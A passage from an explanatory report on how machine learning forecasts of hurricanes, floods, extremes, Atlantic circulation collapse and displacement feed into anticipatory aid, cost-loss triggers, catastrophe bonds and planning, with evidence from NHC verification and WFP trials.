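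The agency saw no momentum to ensure such adoption. Achieving only a fifth of the savings would cut emissions by about 280 million tonnes, slightly less than data centres are projected to emit. This comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, since data centres also store photographs and process payments. But the full saving of 1,400 million tonnes depends on an assumption about what people will do, and UNEP's response rate of 13% shows that a detector can work and still prompt little action.

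Better data would at least narrow the uncertainty about emissions from computing. In June 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on AI companies to disclose the environmental footprint of their data centres and run them entirely on renewable energy by 2030, according to S&P Global's *UN chief urges AI firms to disclose environmental impact* (2026). Disclosure would be most useful if companies separated AI from their other computing and reported how much of their AI computing serves oil and gas extraction.

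## Do machine learning forecasts of storms and floods lead to earlier action?

Cutting emissions won't prevent the storms and floods of the next few decades, so people also need time to prepare for them. Thompson and Gibbins (2026) point out that with enough notice, farmers can harvest early, relief agencies can hand out supplies and families can leave. But a forecast, like a methane alert, helps only if someone acts on it.

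### Forecasting without the equations

Traditional weather models start from measurements of the current atmosphere and solve physical equations for how air, heat and moisture will move, which takes a supercomputer hours.

A learned weather model starts from the same kind of measurements but doesn't solve those equations. Its developers train it on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of several decades of global weather from past observations. The model learns from this record to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours after any given moment. To make a longer forecast, it uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. A five-day forecast with six-hour steps takes 20 steps and runs in minutes, but an early mistake can grow along the way.

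Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) notes in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that developers trained machine learning models on a baseline built by physics-based models.

Because each run takes little computing power, forecasters can start many runs from slightly different conditions, a set called an ensemble. If 300 of 1,000 runs predict hurricane winds in a town, the forecast probability is about 30%. That number is reliable only if the runs differ by the right amount. If they are too similar, the forecast can put a real chance of 30% at almost zero.

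### The 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) first used machine learning models in its operations in 2025. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, the models came from Google DeepMind, the US weather agency NOAA, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which also runs the leading physics-based global model.

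After the season, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026, *Forecast Verification Report*) compared the NHC's official forecasts with those of the models. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual centres of Atlantic storms.

| Forecast | Error 1 day ahead (km) | 3 days ahead (km) | 5 days ahead (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHC official forecast | 58 | 151 | 312 |
| Google DeepMind | 49 | 123 | 321 |
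| ECMWF physics model | 70 | 190 | 323 |
| US physics model (GFS) | 85 | 238 | 671 |

DeepMind's model was clearly better than the official forecast at one and three days and slightly worse at five, although the five-day figures are based on only 59 forecasts. In the eastern Pacific it did best at long range, with a five-day error 22% below the official one. Hogsett says in the Q&A that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, but according to his own agency's figures, that was not true for storm tracks in 2025.

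DeepMind's lead continued in 2026. Up to 6 September, its five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the NHC's, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau and Renard (2026) tested three learned ensembles against ECMWF's physics-based one. The best of them, FGN, gave better location probabilities for 90% of the storms they evaluated in 2025. They still found weaknesses in wind strength and in how much the runs differ, which matter to anyone who acts on the probabilities.

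Learned models vary most in how well they forecast wind strength. DeepMind's roughly matched the official forecast in the Atlantic in 2025. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that ECMWF's learned model predicted tracks better than its physics model in 2025 but showed no skill on strength. ECMWF introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. So far it applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble, which forecasters find more useful. An agency that picked ECMWF's model for its tracks and then used its wind speeds to decide on evacuations could have made a serious mistake.

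### What human forecasters add

Human forecasters still write the official forecast, and they have relied on machine learning models to make some bold predictions. In October 2025, about three days before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica, DeepMind's model made them unusually confident that the storm would strengthen rapidly. Freedman (2025) reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that the National Hurricane Center predicted, for the first time, that a category 1 storm would reach category 5, the highest.

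A year later, the NHC kept its forecast for Hurricane Isaias close to DeepMind's from the start, as KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* describes. Conventional models initially predicted that the storm would head towards southeastern Louisiana. It came ashore near Destin, Florida, as a category 2 hurricane, and DeepMind's model had consistently predicted landfall on that part of the coast, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

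These are two successes picked from two seasons, and both Hogsett and DeepMind warn against judging a model by one storm. DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors of any forecast for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September 2026. Its weakness was that its predictions jumped around from run to run, while the NHC moved its track steadily east. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief quoted by Local 10, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

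The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness. If a county orders an evacuation in the morning, cancels it at noon and orders it again in the evening, fewer people will leave the second time. A score based on average distance doesn't measure the benefit of avoiding such reversals. Learned models can be consistent too. The NHC's director, Michael Brennan, said the center relied on them for Isaias partly because they were more consistent than the physics models.

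Forecasters also decide which models suit a particular storm, combine them, and explain the danger to the public. They don't know why a machine learning model makes a particular forecast. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ that this makes him and his colleagues uncomfortable. Physics models help because they make different kinds of errors, so forecasters have a reason to look again when the two kinds of model disagree. If forecasters get used to siding with DeepMind's model whenever this happens, that check will become much weaker.

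### Rivers that nobody measures

Flood forecasters have less data, since many rivers have no gauge to record their level or flow. A machine learning model can be trained on rivers with gauges to learn how rainfall turns into flow in basins that differ in slope and soil, for example. It can then make predictions for similar rivers without gauges.

Google piloted flood forecasts in India in 2018 (Hunt, 2026, *Ask a Scientist*). Its river forecasts now cover more than 2 billion people in 150 countries, according to *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026).

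A forecast can cover a region without being accurate there. *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (2025) tested forecasts on 17 basins that the researchers treated as if they had no gauges. A standard neural network became less accurate as the researchers cut the number of training basins from 70 to 20 or 30, and it was sometimes less accurate with 20 or 30 than with three. A model that combined several simpler ones did better. In regions with few gauges, developers have little local data for training a model or checking its forecasts.

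Another machine learning model, *AIFL* (2026), matched or beat Google's at 43% of 1,218 river stations, but at some of the others it performed poorly while Google's did reasonably well. At most 15% of its warnings of fairly common floods were false alarms, and it gave no false alarms for floods expected once in ten years or less often. A model can avoid false alarms by issuing warnings only when a flood is nearly certain, but it then misses other floods.

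Flash floods are even harder to forecast because they often happen far from any gauge, usually within six hours of heavy rain. Google's researchers used a language model to extract the times and places of past floods from news reports, then trained a forecasting model on that data. The forecasting model estimates whether a flash flood is likely in the next 24 hours in each 20-by-20-kilometre square.

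Zlydenko and Cohen compare Google's model with official US flash flood warnings, which by their estimate catch 22% of major floods. A reported flood follows 44% of the warnings. If both rates applied to the same 100 floods, the warnings would catch 22, miss 78 and include 28 false alarms. They say the model does about as well in many of the countries that floods hit most often. The true share of correct warnings is probably higher, since newspapers don't report every flood. For many African countries, Zlydenko and Cohen had too few recorded floods to measure how many the model misses. The model covers only fairly densely populated areas, where news reports are more common.

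A small average error doesn't guarantee good warnings either. *Hapi* (2026), a study of another learned flood model, points out that a forecast can be close on average and still be wrong about whether a river will cross the flood threshold. The person using the forecast has to make a yes-or-no decision, and the right balance between missed floods and false alarms depends on the consequences of each.

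### How likely does a flood have to be?

The cost–loss rule makes this balance explicit. Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that acting avoids if the flood comes, and *p* the forecast probability of the flood. Acting costs *C* for certain. Not acting costs *pL* on average. So it pays to act when

*p* > *C*/*L*.

Suppose that moving a district's food stocks and livestock costs $100,000 and avoids a loss of $1 million if the district floods. Then the cost-loss ratio, *C*/*L*, is 10%, and the district should act whenever the probability of a flood is higher than that. When it acts on a probability of 11%, about eight out of nine alarms will be false.

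In an invented example, the district receives 100 forecasts. Sixty give a 5% chance of a flood, 30 give 20%, and 10 give 60%. If the probabilities are accurate, 15 floods follow.

| Rule | Times the district acts | False alarms | Cost ($ million) | Loss avoided ($ million) | Net saving ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 100 | 85 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Act above 10% | 40 | 28 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
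| Act above 50% | 10 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

The 10% rule saves the most money, although 70% of its alarms are false. An official who waits until a flood is more likely than not will raise only four false alarms and so look better informed, but will cost the district $3 million.

By the same reasoning, a forecast that looks useless can still be worth acting on. For extreme rain in Myanmar, LSE reports that more than 80% of the alarms given two days ahead were false. The district would still gain by acting on them if the true figure were 85%, but not if it were 95%.

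The rule does assume that a false alarm costs nothing beyond *C*. In January 2017, police in Essex, on the English coast, knocked on 2,000 doors before a predicted storm surge, but only 140 people registered at an evacuation centre. Some may have gone to relatives. RMS (2017), a company that models catastrophes, cites media reports that many residents expected another false alarm. If each false alarm does further damage *F* by making people less willing to respond, the threshold becomes

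*p* > (*C* + *F*) / (*L* + *F*).

With *F* at $50,000, it rises from 10% to about 14%. *F* is very hard to measure, and it should be much larger for an evacuation than for moving food stocks, which the public may not notice.

A limited budget also raises the threshold. A fund that can pay only once a year shouldn't spend everything on an 11% chance of a flood in June if a worse one may come in August. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a loss. If *L* includes only property, poor districts will get less protection than rich ones because their houses are worth less.

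### Does early money help?

Relief agencies apply a version of this rule when they take anticipatory action, which means providing aid based on a forecast, before the disaster or its worst effects. They agree beforehand on a trigger, a forecast threshold at which they release funds.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of World Food Programme (WFP) flood payments in Nepal in 2022 and Bangladesh in 2024, reported in *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned 438 villages to receive the same amount of money at different times, and surveyed almost 7,000 households. Every group received a flood warning.

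| | Nepal | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per household | $115 | $41 |
| Early payments began | 2 days after the flood peak | 2 days before the peak |
| Later payments | About 6 weeks after the peak | About 1 month after; a third group, 2 months after |

In the first weeks, before the later groups received their money, households paid early scored 2.4% higher on a measure of diet and relied 7% less on coping strategies such as eating smaller meals. They also reported fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression (by 0.1 standard deviations) and more satisfaction with life (by 0.18 standard deviations). In Bangladesh, they saved more and borrowed less. The diet result is the least certain (*p* = 0.06) and comes mainly from Nepal.

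Once the later group had been paid, the two groups were about equally well off. This favours early payment, because households gained several weeks of better food and lost nothing afterwards. In Bangladesh, families who were paid early were still eating better six weeks later than the third group, who had not yet received anything. It is therefore unlikely that the first two groups ended up equal because the early money had run out and the late money had done nothing.

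The trial does not test the main risk of acting on a forecast. A severe flood followed the trigger in both countries, and WFP chose the recipients in every group before the flood, so the results include neither false alarms nor money sent to families who turned out not to need it. WFP warns that early aid can be less accurately targeted. The trial also provides evidence for sending money quickly but not for machine learning, because the triggers relied on GloFAS, a physics-based global flood forecast, and in Bangladesh on national forecasts too.

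An earlier study in Bangladesh found larger effects with a weaker design. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* reports that in July 2020, WFP sent about $53 per household to reach some 145,000 people a few days before the flood peak, 100 days sooner than in the previous year's floods. Researchers compared recipients with similar households that WFP had failed to reach because the flood came quickly and Covid-19 restricted movement. CSAE, an economics research centre at Oxford, reports that recipients were 52% less likely to go a day without eating. An earlier version of the study, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, put this at 36%. Such a large revision is a reason not to rely on the exact number, though both versions found a substantial effect.

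Anticipation Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods?* describes an evaluation in Bangladesh in which early cash payments did not reduce borrowing, possibly because they were too small. Recipients were also more likely than other households to be unable to work for an extended period after the flood.

A poor family can still spend an early payment of $41 on food if the flood never comes, whereas an unnecessary evacuation only disrupts their lives. The effective cost *C* of an early payment is therefore less than the payment itself, so agencies can set a lower threshold for paying cash than for evacuating people, though they still need enough money left for the next flood.

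### Deciding beforehand or on the day

The clearest link between a machine learning forecast and earlier action comes from Nigeria. In July 2025, the government and relief agencies approved a plan for floods on the Benue River in Adamawa State, with thresholds based on GloFAS and Google's flood forecasts. The river forecasts reached those thresholds on 7 September. The government's hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed the forecasts before funding was released, according to Anticipation Hub (2025).

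The plan made $7 million available. Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025) reports that WFP delivered cash to more than 83,500 people within 72 hours. Christian and colleagues note that conventional flood aid from WFP often takes two to three months to arrive. *Nigeria*, from OCHA, the United Nations office that coordinates relief, records that the flood came as predicted. It is unclear whether Google's forecast made the aid faster, since the trigger also used GloFAS, and much of the speed surely came from having the money and the lists of recipients ready.

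In the same year, people further down the river system were warned but didn't have the money to act. In *From early warnings to anticipatory action*, Pelumi and Ogunwumi (2026) describe a woman in Ibaji, Kogi State, who heard a clear radio alert that the Benue and the Niger were rising fast. She had heard such warnings before. They use her story to explain that accurate warnings often fail to produce action because families can't do what is needed in time. A more accurate model would do little to help a family that can't pay for transport or has nowhere to go.

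A trigger agreed beforehand avoids an argument about money as a flood develops. It also protects officials who act on a 15% chance, because they can point to a rule that everyone accepted. However, it makes the response rigid. Nigeria's plan covered four local government areas, but floods affected 112 across the region, according to WFP, which had no contingency funds for the rest.

A trigger can also go off for a danger its designers did not have in mind. OCHA had prepared a plan for drought in Somalia that would release money if projected hunger crossed a threshold. In June 2020 locusts, Covid-19 and flooding pushed the projection over the threshold, and the plan released $15 million. The hunger was a real concern, so the money was not necessarily wasted. But a hunger projection doesn't show whether the cause is drought or flooding. Measures prepared for a drought may be useless in a flood,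 so someone had to rethink what to spend the money on.

The opposite problem came up in Mozambique, where a cyclone was heading for Buzi District with forecast winds slightly below the agreed threshold for early action. Anticipation Hub reports that officials and relief workers consulted the national weather institute and Météo-France, the French weather service, and decided to act anyway. This seems sensible, since wind forecasts are often wrong by more than a few kilometres an hour. But if officials can always find reasons to act just below the threshold, or not to act just above it, the threshold loses much of its value.

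Splitting the trigger into two stages makes the response less dependent on a single threshold. In Nepal, a forecast that the river will pass a threshold in seven days releases money for preparations, and a second trigger closer to the flood starts the delivery of aid, according to UNICEF. The 2020 plan in Bangladesh used stages ten and five days ahead, according to the Center for Global Development. This follows from the cost–loss rule, because preparations are cheap enough to start on a weak forecast, while the expensive step can wait for a better one. Participants in the Nigerian review also asked for triggers with several layers, and for funds that carry over to the next year if no flood comes.

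People make most of the decisions in these plans months in advance, when they choose the threshold, the places and the actions, as with the closure level of the Maeslant Barrier. A short check on the day can catch a broken gauge or the wrong kind of disaster, but paying out should be the default. An official who blocks a payment, or makes one below the threshold, should have to write down why, so that reviewers can later compare those decisions with what the trigger would have done.

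## Can models warn of catastrophes that have no precedent in their data?

Relief agencies can use past floods to set a flood trigger, but the worst disasters may have no precedent. Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, was the first category 5 hurricane to make landfall there since records began in 1851, according to *Hurricane Melissa triggers $150mn World Bank cat bond for Jamaica* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2025). An insurer who relied only on that record would have put the chance of such a landfall at zero.

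### How a catastrophe model estimates losses

Insurers and governments therefore use catastrophe models, which simulate many possible disasters and estimate the probability of losses of each size. A catastrophe model has four parts.

1. **Simulated events.** A program generates thousands of years of storms, including some stronger than any on record, and gives each a yearly probability.
2. **Hazard.** For each storm, it calculates the wind speed or water depth at every location.
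3. **Exposure.** A database lists the people, buildings and crops at each location and what the property is worth.
4. **Vulnerability.** Damage curves convert the hazard into losses. For example, the same wind might destroy 10% of the value of a concrete house and 60% of the value of a wooden one.

Suppose that the simulated storms for a small country fall into three groups.

| Storm | Yearly chance | Loss ($ million) | Chance × loss ($ million) |
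|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Moderate | 4% | 200 | 8 |
| Mild | 10% | 30 | 3 |

The average annual loss of $21 million is a reasonable starting point for an insurance premium, but a poor guide to how much money the government needs available. If it saved $21 million a year, it would need almost 48 years to save $1 billion, and the chance of at least one severe storm in that time is about 38%. The worst event therefore determines how large the reserves or the insurance cover must be.

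The probability of the worst event is the hardest to check. If severe storms have a yearly chance of 1%, a 40-year record has a 67% chance of containing none. If the yearly chance is 2%, that figure is still 45%. A record without a severe storm therefore does little to show which yearly chance is right, although the average annual loss is $21 million at 1% and $31 million at 2%.

Researchers have begun to generate "gray swans", events that are physically possible but absent from the record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The altered storm turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. (Lower pressure generally means a stronger storm.) Emergency planners could use such a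 storm in an exercise. But the method is designed to find a bad outcome, so it doesn't show how likely that outcome is.

A modeller needs a very large number of simulated years to estimate probabilities. Emulators can produce these with little computation, and *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) pairs an emulator with a climate model to do this. But if a learned model makes its strongest storms too weak, a catastrophe model that uses those storms will underestimate the largest losses.

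### Hiding the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested for this weakness in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained FourCastNet, a learned weather model, on global weather from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed all data containing tropical storms of roughly category 3 or above. For a control, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They then used each version to forecast 20 category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

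The control did about as well as a version trained on all the data, so losing a quarter of the data did not matter in itself. The version without strong storms was just as good at forecasting ordinary weather and storm tracks, but it greatly underestimated the strength of the category 5 storms. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. An official would have seen a forecast of a much less dangerous hurricane, and neither the forecast nor the model's good scores on everyday weather would have shown her that anything was wrong.

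Removing strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data hurt performance less. For three of 13 storms in the western Pacific, a version trained without that basin's strong storms did about as well as the version trained on all the data. It had apparently learned from strong storms in other basins.

Learning from other regions may also explain two successful forecasts of extreme rain in Dubai. In April 2024, rainfall around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours, while the maximum in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, note that the training data included many similar storms with at least as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere.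 They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai.

A forecaster facing an unprecedented storm should therefore ask whether a similar storm of at least the same strength has happened anywhere in the world. If not, she has much less reason to trust a learned model. Systems newer than FourCastNet might do better, but Sun and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with GraphCast or AIFS because of the cost of retraining them from scratch.

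### Record heat, cold and wind

Researchers can test newer models without retraining them by checking their forecasts of weather that broke local records. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) took the highest and lowest values for each place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, then examined forecasts for times in 2018 and 2020 when the weather fell outside that range. They compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third learned model with ECMWF's high-resolution physics model. The learned models mostly did better on average weather, but the physics model did better on record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length.

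The learned models erred in the dangerous direction, predicting too few records, hot extremes that were too cool and cold extremes that were too mild. The errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the models can't extrapolate properly.

These models' training may also explain their underestimates. Suppose that temperatures of 38 °C and 44 °C are equally likely tomorrow, and the local record is 42 °C. A model trained to minimise squared error should predict the average, 41 °C. It will be 3 °C too low on half of such days and 3 °C too high on the other half. A study of only the record-breaking days will include only the underestimates. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Beyond the record* and conclude that growing underestimates don't prove a limit on extrapolation.

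This is a good defence of the models but not of relying on their single forecasts, because a forecast of 41 °C does not show the even chance of breaking the record, as an ensemble would. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one on heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every run in the physics ensemble. The figure was 9–17% for DeepMind's FGN and 11–21% for GenCast, another DeepMind model. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but it still did worse than the learned models on scores that also count false alarms.

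The gap was smaller in measurements from weather stations. Half of the station records were still higher than every run in the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. Someone who plans only for the hottest run would often underestimate the heat with either kind of ensemble.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that learned ensembles did better than the physics ensemble on record heat and cold in 2022, with mixed results for wind. Much of the improvement for heat came from fewer false alarms. Two days ahead, the physics ensemble predicted the most extreme heat records about eight times as often as they occurred, while two of the four learned ensembles predicted them only about two-thirds as often as they occurred. Fewer false alarms are useful, but they don't show that a model predicts more of the disasters that do occur. The data contained only 28 cases of such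 extreme heat, and for less extreme records the ranking could change depending on which dataset the researchers treated as the truth.

These results are evidence that learned models can forecast beyond local records. They don't refute the FourCastNet experiment, because a record for one town may be ordinary weather somewhere else.

For storms in 2025, Chalumeau and Renard found that FGN and GenCast located the strongest winds better than the physics ensemble but made them too weak. The forecast winds stayed close in strength to those in the models' original training data, which also underestimates peak winds. If damage rises with the cube of wind speed, forecasting a wind speed 10% too low understates the damage by 27%. Better training data can help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a learned model, trained partly on a database of cyclones, that forecasts cyclone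 strength better than a specialised physics model. Zhang and colleagues recommend that agencies keep running physics models alongside learned ones, which seems sensible while there is so little evidence on the rarest events.

### Can anyone date a collapse of the Atlantic circulation?

Weather forecasters can learn from other storms, but nobody has measured a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. Evidence from the distant past suggests that the AMOC has shifted abruptly before, so many scientists consider it a possible tipping element, a part of the climate that can change state once it passes a threshold.

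Researchers look for early-warning signals in how the circulation recovers from small disturbances. A ball in a deep bowl quickly rolls back to the bottom after a push, but in a shallow bowl it takes longer and wanders further. A simple model of this is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = φ*x*ₜ + *noise*.

Here *x* is the distance from the normal state, and φ is the share of a disturbance that remains a year later. The variance of *x* is the variance of the noise divided by (1 − φ²). As φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples. If φ reaches 1, the system no longer returns to normal. Rising φ and rising variance are therefore the classic warning signals.

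Some researchers have used such signals to estimate a date. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023) estimates the time of tipping from about 150 years of indirect evidence, mainly sea surface temperatures, though it describes the conditions for an early warning as only "marginally fulfilled". Panahi, Kong and colleagues (2024) applied machine learning to simulated and observed data in *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, and put a potential collapse between 2040 and 2065.

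A small error in φ can change such dates greatly. In an invented example, φ appears to have risen from 0.5 to 0.7 over the past century. If it keeps rising in a straight line, which is itself an assumption, it will reach 1 in 150 years. But if today's value is really 0.8, it will take only 67 years, and if it is 0.6, it will take 400. An estimate of φ from thirty yearly measurements can easily be off by 0.1, and according to *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025), direct monitoring covers less than three decades.

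Critics also argue that slow natural fluctuations can produce the same signals with no tipping point nearby, according to *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026). The paper tests the use of AI in writing climate assessments, so its summaries warrant some caution. It assigns low confidence to any estimate of timing and cites a simulation in which the circulation collapsed up to 1,300 years after passing its threshold. But a large random disturbance could tip the system before it slows down noticeably.

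Machine learning might find subtler patterns than φ and variance. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) used 50,000 simulated collapses and found that the classic signals had no skill 200 years ahead. But no collapse has been observed, so a detector has to learn from simulations, and nobody can check its predictions against past collapses. If the ocean behaves differently from the simulations, a real collapse would fall outside the detector's training distribution. Policymakers should not base a policy on the date it gives, but uncertainty about the date is not evidence of safety.

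### Jamaica's catastrophe bond

A government can arrange money for a catastrophe without being able to predict it. In 2024, the World Bank issued a $150 million catastrophe bond for Jamaica. Investors in such a bond earn interest but lose the money they put up if a disaster meets conditions set in advance, which for Jamaica concerned a hurricane's path and central pressure. Within two weeks of Hurricane Melissa's landfall, an independent company had checked the measurements and concluded that Jamaica should receive the full amount (World Bank, 2025). The full $150 million was still available, so the bond had paid nothing for any earlier storm.

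This formula used measurements of the storm, not a forecast, so it would have worked even if every weather model had failed to predict Melissa. Nobody had to assess damaged houses first, and neither side could argue about whether Jamaica deserved the money. Investors still need a catastrophe model to decide what interest to demand, but an error in that model affects the price of the cover, not whether it pays out.

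The disadvantage is that pressure and path are only a rough guide to damage. If a bond pays when the pressure falls below 940 hPa, a storm at 941 hPa could stall and flood the whole island but trigger no payment, while a faster storm at 939 hPa could do less harm and trigger the full payment. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk. A committee with discretion could pay after the first storm, but it could also delay or give in to political pressure, and investors would probably charge more if they couldn't tell when they would lose their money. The officials in Mozambique acted on a forecast just below their threshold, which a bond's terms wouldn't allow.

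Jamaica reduces this problem with several kinds of cover. According to the World Bank's *Jamaica Preparedness Delivers After Devastating Hurricane* (2025), a regional insurance facility paid $70.8 million under a cyclone policy and $21.1 million for heavy rainfall, which a rule based on pressure could miss. The government also has budget reserves and credit arranged in advance. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes the bond's replacement, which provides $200 million of cover for four hurricane seasons. The government should review the formula after near misses as well as payouts.

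### Acting without a trustworthy probability

Some researchers argue that climate science pays too little attention to extreme outcomes. In the example of the three storms, the rarest accounts for nearly half of the average loss, so a study of only the likely cases would greatly underestimate that loss.

Others reply that extreme scenarios already get plenty of attention, that readers mistake them for forecasts, and that more research may not produce a usable probability. The work on the Atlantic circulation supports the last point. Lin and Emanuel, who brought the term "gray swan" into climate science, think predicting one is useful only if the prediction includes some statement of its likelihood, according to *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy*. That seems too strict, because an exercise based on an unprecedented flood can reveal that a hospital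 keeps its emergency generators in the basement, whatever the flood's probability. The objections are better reasons to label extreme scenarios clearly than to neglect them.

A decision-maker can also use the cost–loss rule in reverse, to find how likely a disaster would have to be for a measure to pay off. If moving the hospital's generators upstairs costs $2 million and would avoid a loss of $400 million, the move is worthwhile as long as the chance of such a flood over the building's lifetime is above 0.5%. She can approve it even if experts' estimates range from 1% to 10%, because they all exceed that threshold. A $300 million sea wall that prevents the same loss would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 75%, so she might reserve the land now and wait for better evidence before building.

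This calculation uses an average, so it isn't enough when one loss would ruin the country. In that case, it makes sense for the government to limit the loss it will accept and pay for insurance, reserves or stronger defences to stay within that limit, even if they cost more than they save on average. No country can insure itself in this way against a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. But the risk of passing the threshold probably grows with total emissions, so cutting them is worthwhile even if no one can predict when the collapse would happen.

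## Can migration and conflict linked to climate be predicted?

A catastrophe model can estimate how many houses a storm will destroy, but not where their residents will go. Some will stay with relatives nearby, others will leave for a city, and others won't have the money to go anywhere. Governments and relief agencies want to predict these movements and to know in advance whether drought or flooding will coincide with violence. Modellers offer them three products that are easy to confuse.

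| Product | Example | Looks ahead | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration scenario | The World Bank's Groundswell reports | To 2050 | How many people would move under a set of assumptions |
| Displacement forecast | The Danish Refugee Council's Foresight model | Months to three years | How many displaced people to expect |
| Conflict warning | The Water, Peace and Security tool | Up to a year | Where deadly violence is likely |

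### The 216 million figure

The best-known number in this field is Groundswell's projection that 216 million people could move within their own countries by 2050 (World Bank, *Climate change could force 216 million people to migrate*, 2021). That total includes as many as 86 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa, 49 million in East Asia and the Pacific, and 40 million in South Asia.

Groundswell uses a gravity model, which is a formula and not a machine learning system. As in physics, a place attracts more strongly if it is large and close. A simple version is

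*pull* = *A* × *P* / *d*²,

where *P* is the population of the destination, *d* is its distance and *A* measures how good conditions are there. Suppose farmers can move to a town of 100,000 people 50 km away or a city of 900,000 people 150 km away. With equal conditions, the two pull equally, so each receives half the migrants. If a drought halves the town's *A*, the city will receive two-thirds.

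Groundswell's version is more elaborate. According to the Environmental Peacebuilding Association's *Digital Technologies for Environmental Peacebuilding*, it weighs the conditions that push people out of one place against those that attract them to another. The modellers compare a run that includes climate impacts with one that leaves them out, to isolate the part of the population shift that slow climate change could explain. If a district has 100,000 people in 2050 without the impacts and 80,000 with them, they attribute a net loss of 20,000 people to climate change.

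Nobody will be able to check this number, even in 2050, because that would require comparing the real world with one without climate impacts. Groundswell also gives no probabilities for its figures. The 216 million is the high end of the pessimistic scenario. The low end of the most climate-friendly scenario is 48 million, according to State of the Planet (2021), a news site of Columbia University, whose researchers helped build the model. (The Christian Science Monitor's *Severe climate could displace 200 million by 2050, report finds* gives 44 million.) Much of the gap depends on emissions and development policies that governments haven't chosen yet, so calling 216 million a forecast assumes that they will choose badly.

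Total climate migration could also exceed this figure. Devex's *Climate change could internally displace 216M people, World Bank warns* points out that it leaves out people who cross borders and everyone in high-income countries. It covers migration driven by slow changes such as water scarcity, falling crop yields and rising seas, but not people fleeing a cyclone. Planners can use it to ask which regions may need more housing and water in 2050, but not to work out how many tents a relief agency should buy next year.

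### Counting the displaced in advance

The Danish Refugee Council, a relief organisation, built Foresight with IBM for this shorter-term planning. It has been in use since early 2020, according to *An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment* by Nair, Madsen and Kjærum. Foresight predicts the total number of people whom violence and other crises have driven from their homes in a given country, one to three years ahead. Analysts can also change the conditions to see, for example, what the model predicts if a conflict gets worse.

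The current version draws on 148 indicators from 18 open data sources, according to the Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026). Its models are gradient-boosted trees, which consist of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The developers train a separate model for each year ahead, using data since 1995, and estimate uncertainty from errors on past data.

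Humanitarian Data Exchange's *Future Displacement Forecasts* reports an average error of 19% across 188 forecasts, half of which were less than 10% off. In early tests on Afghanistan and Myanmar, the Danish Refugee Council had reported average errors of 8% and 10% for the first year, so the model has been less accurate in wider use than those tests suggested.

Even a 10% error is hard to judge on its own, because the total number of displaced people usually changes slowly. Suppose a country has 2 million displaced people this year and 2.2 million next year. A forecast of no change would be only 9% off, but would miss all 200,000 people who need new shelter. A fairer test would compare Foresight with a no-change forecast and score the predicted increase as well as the total.

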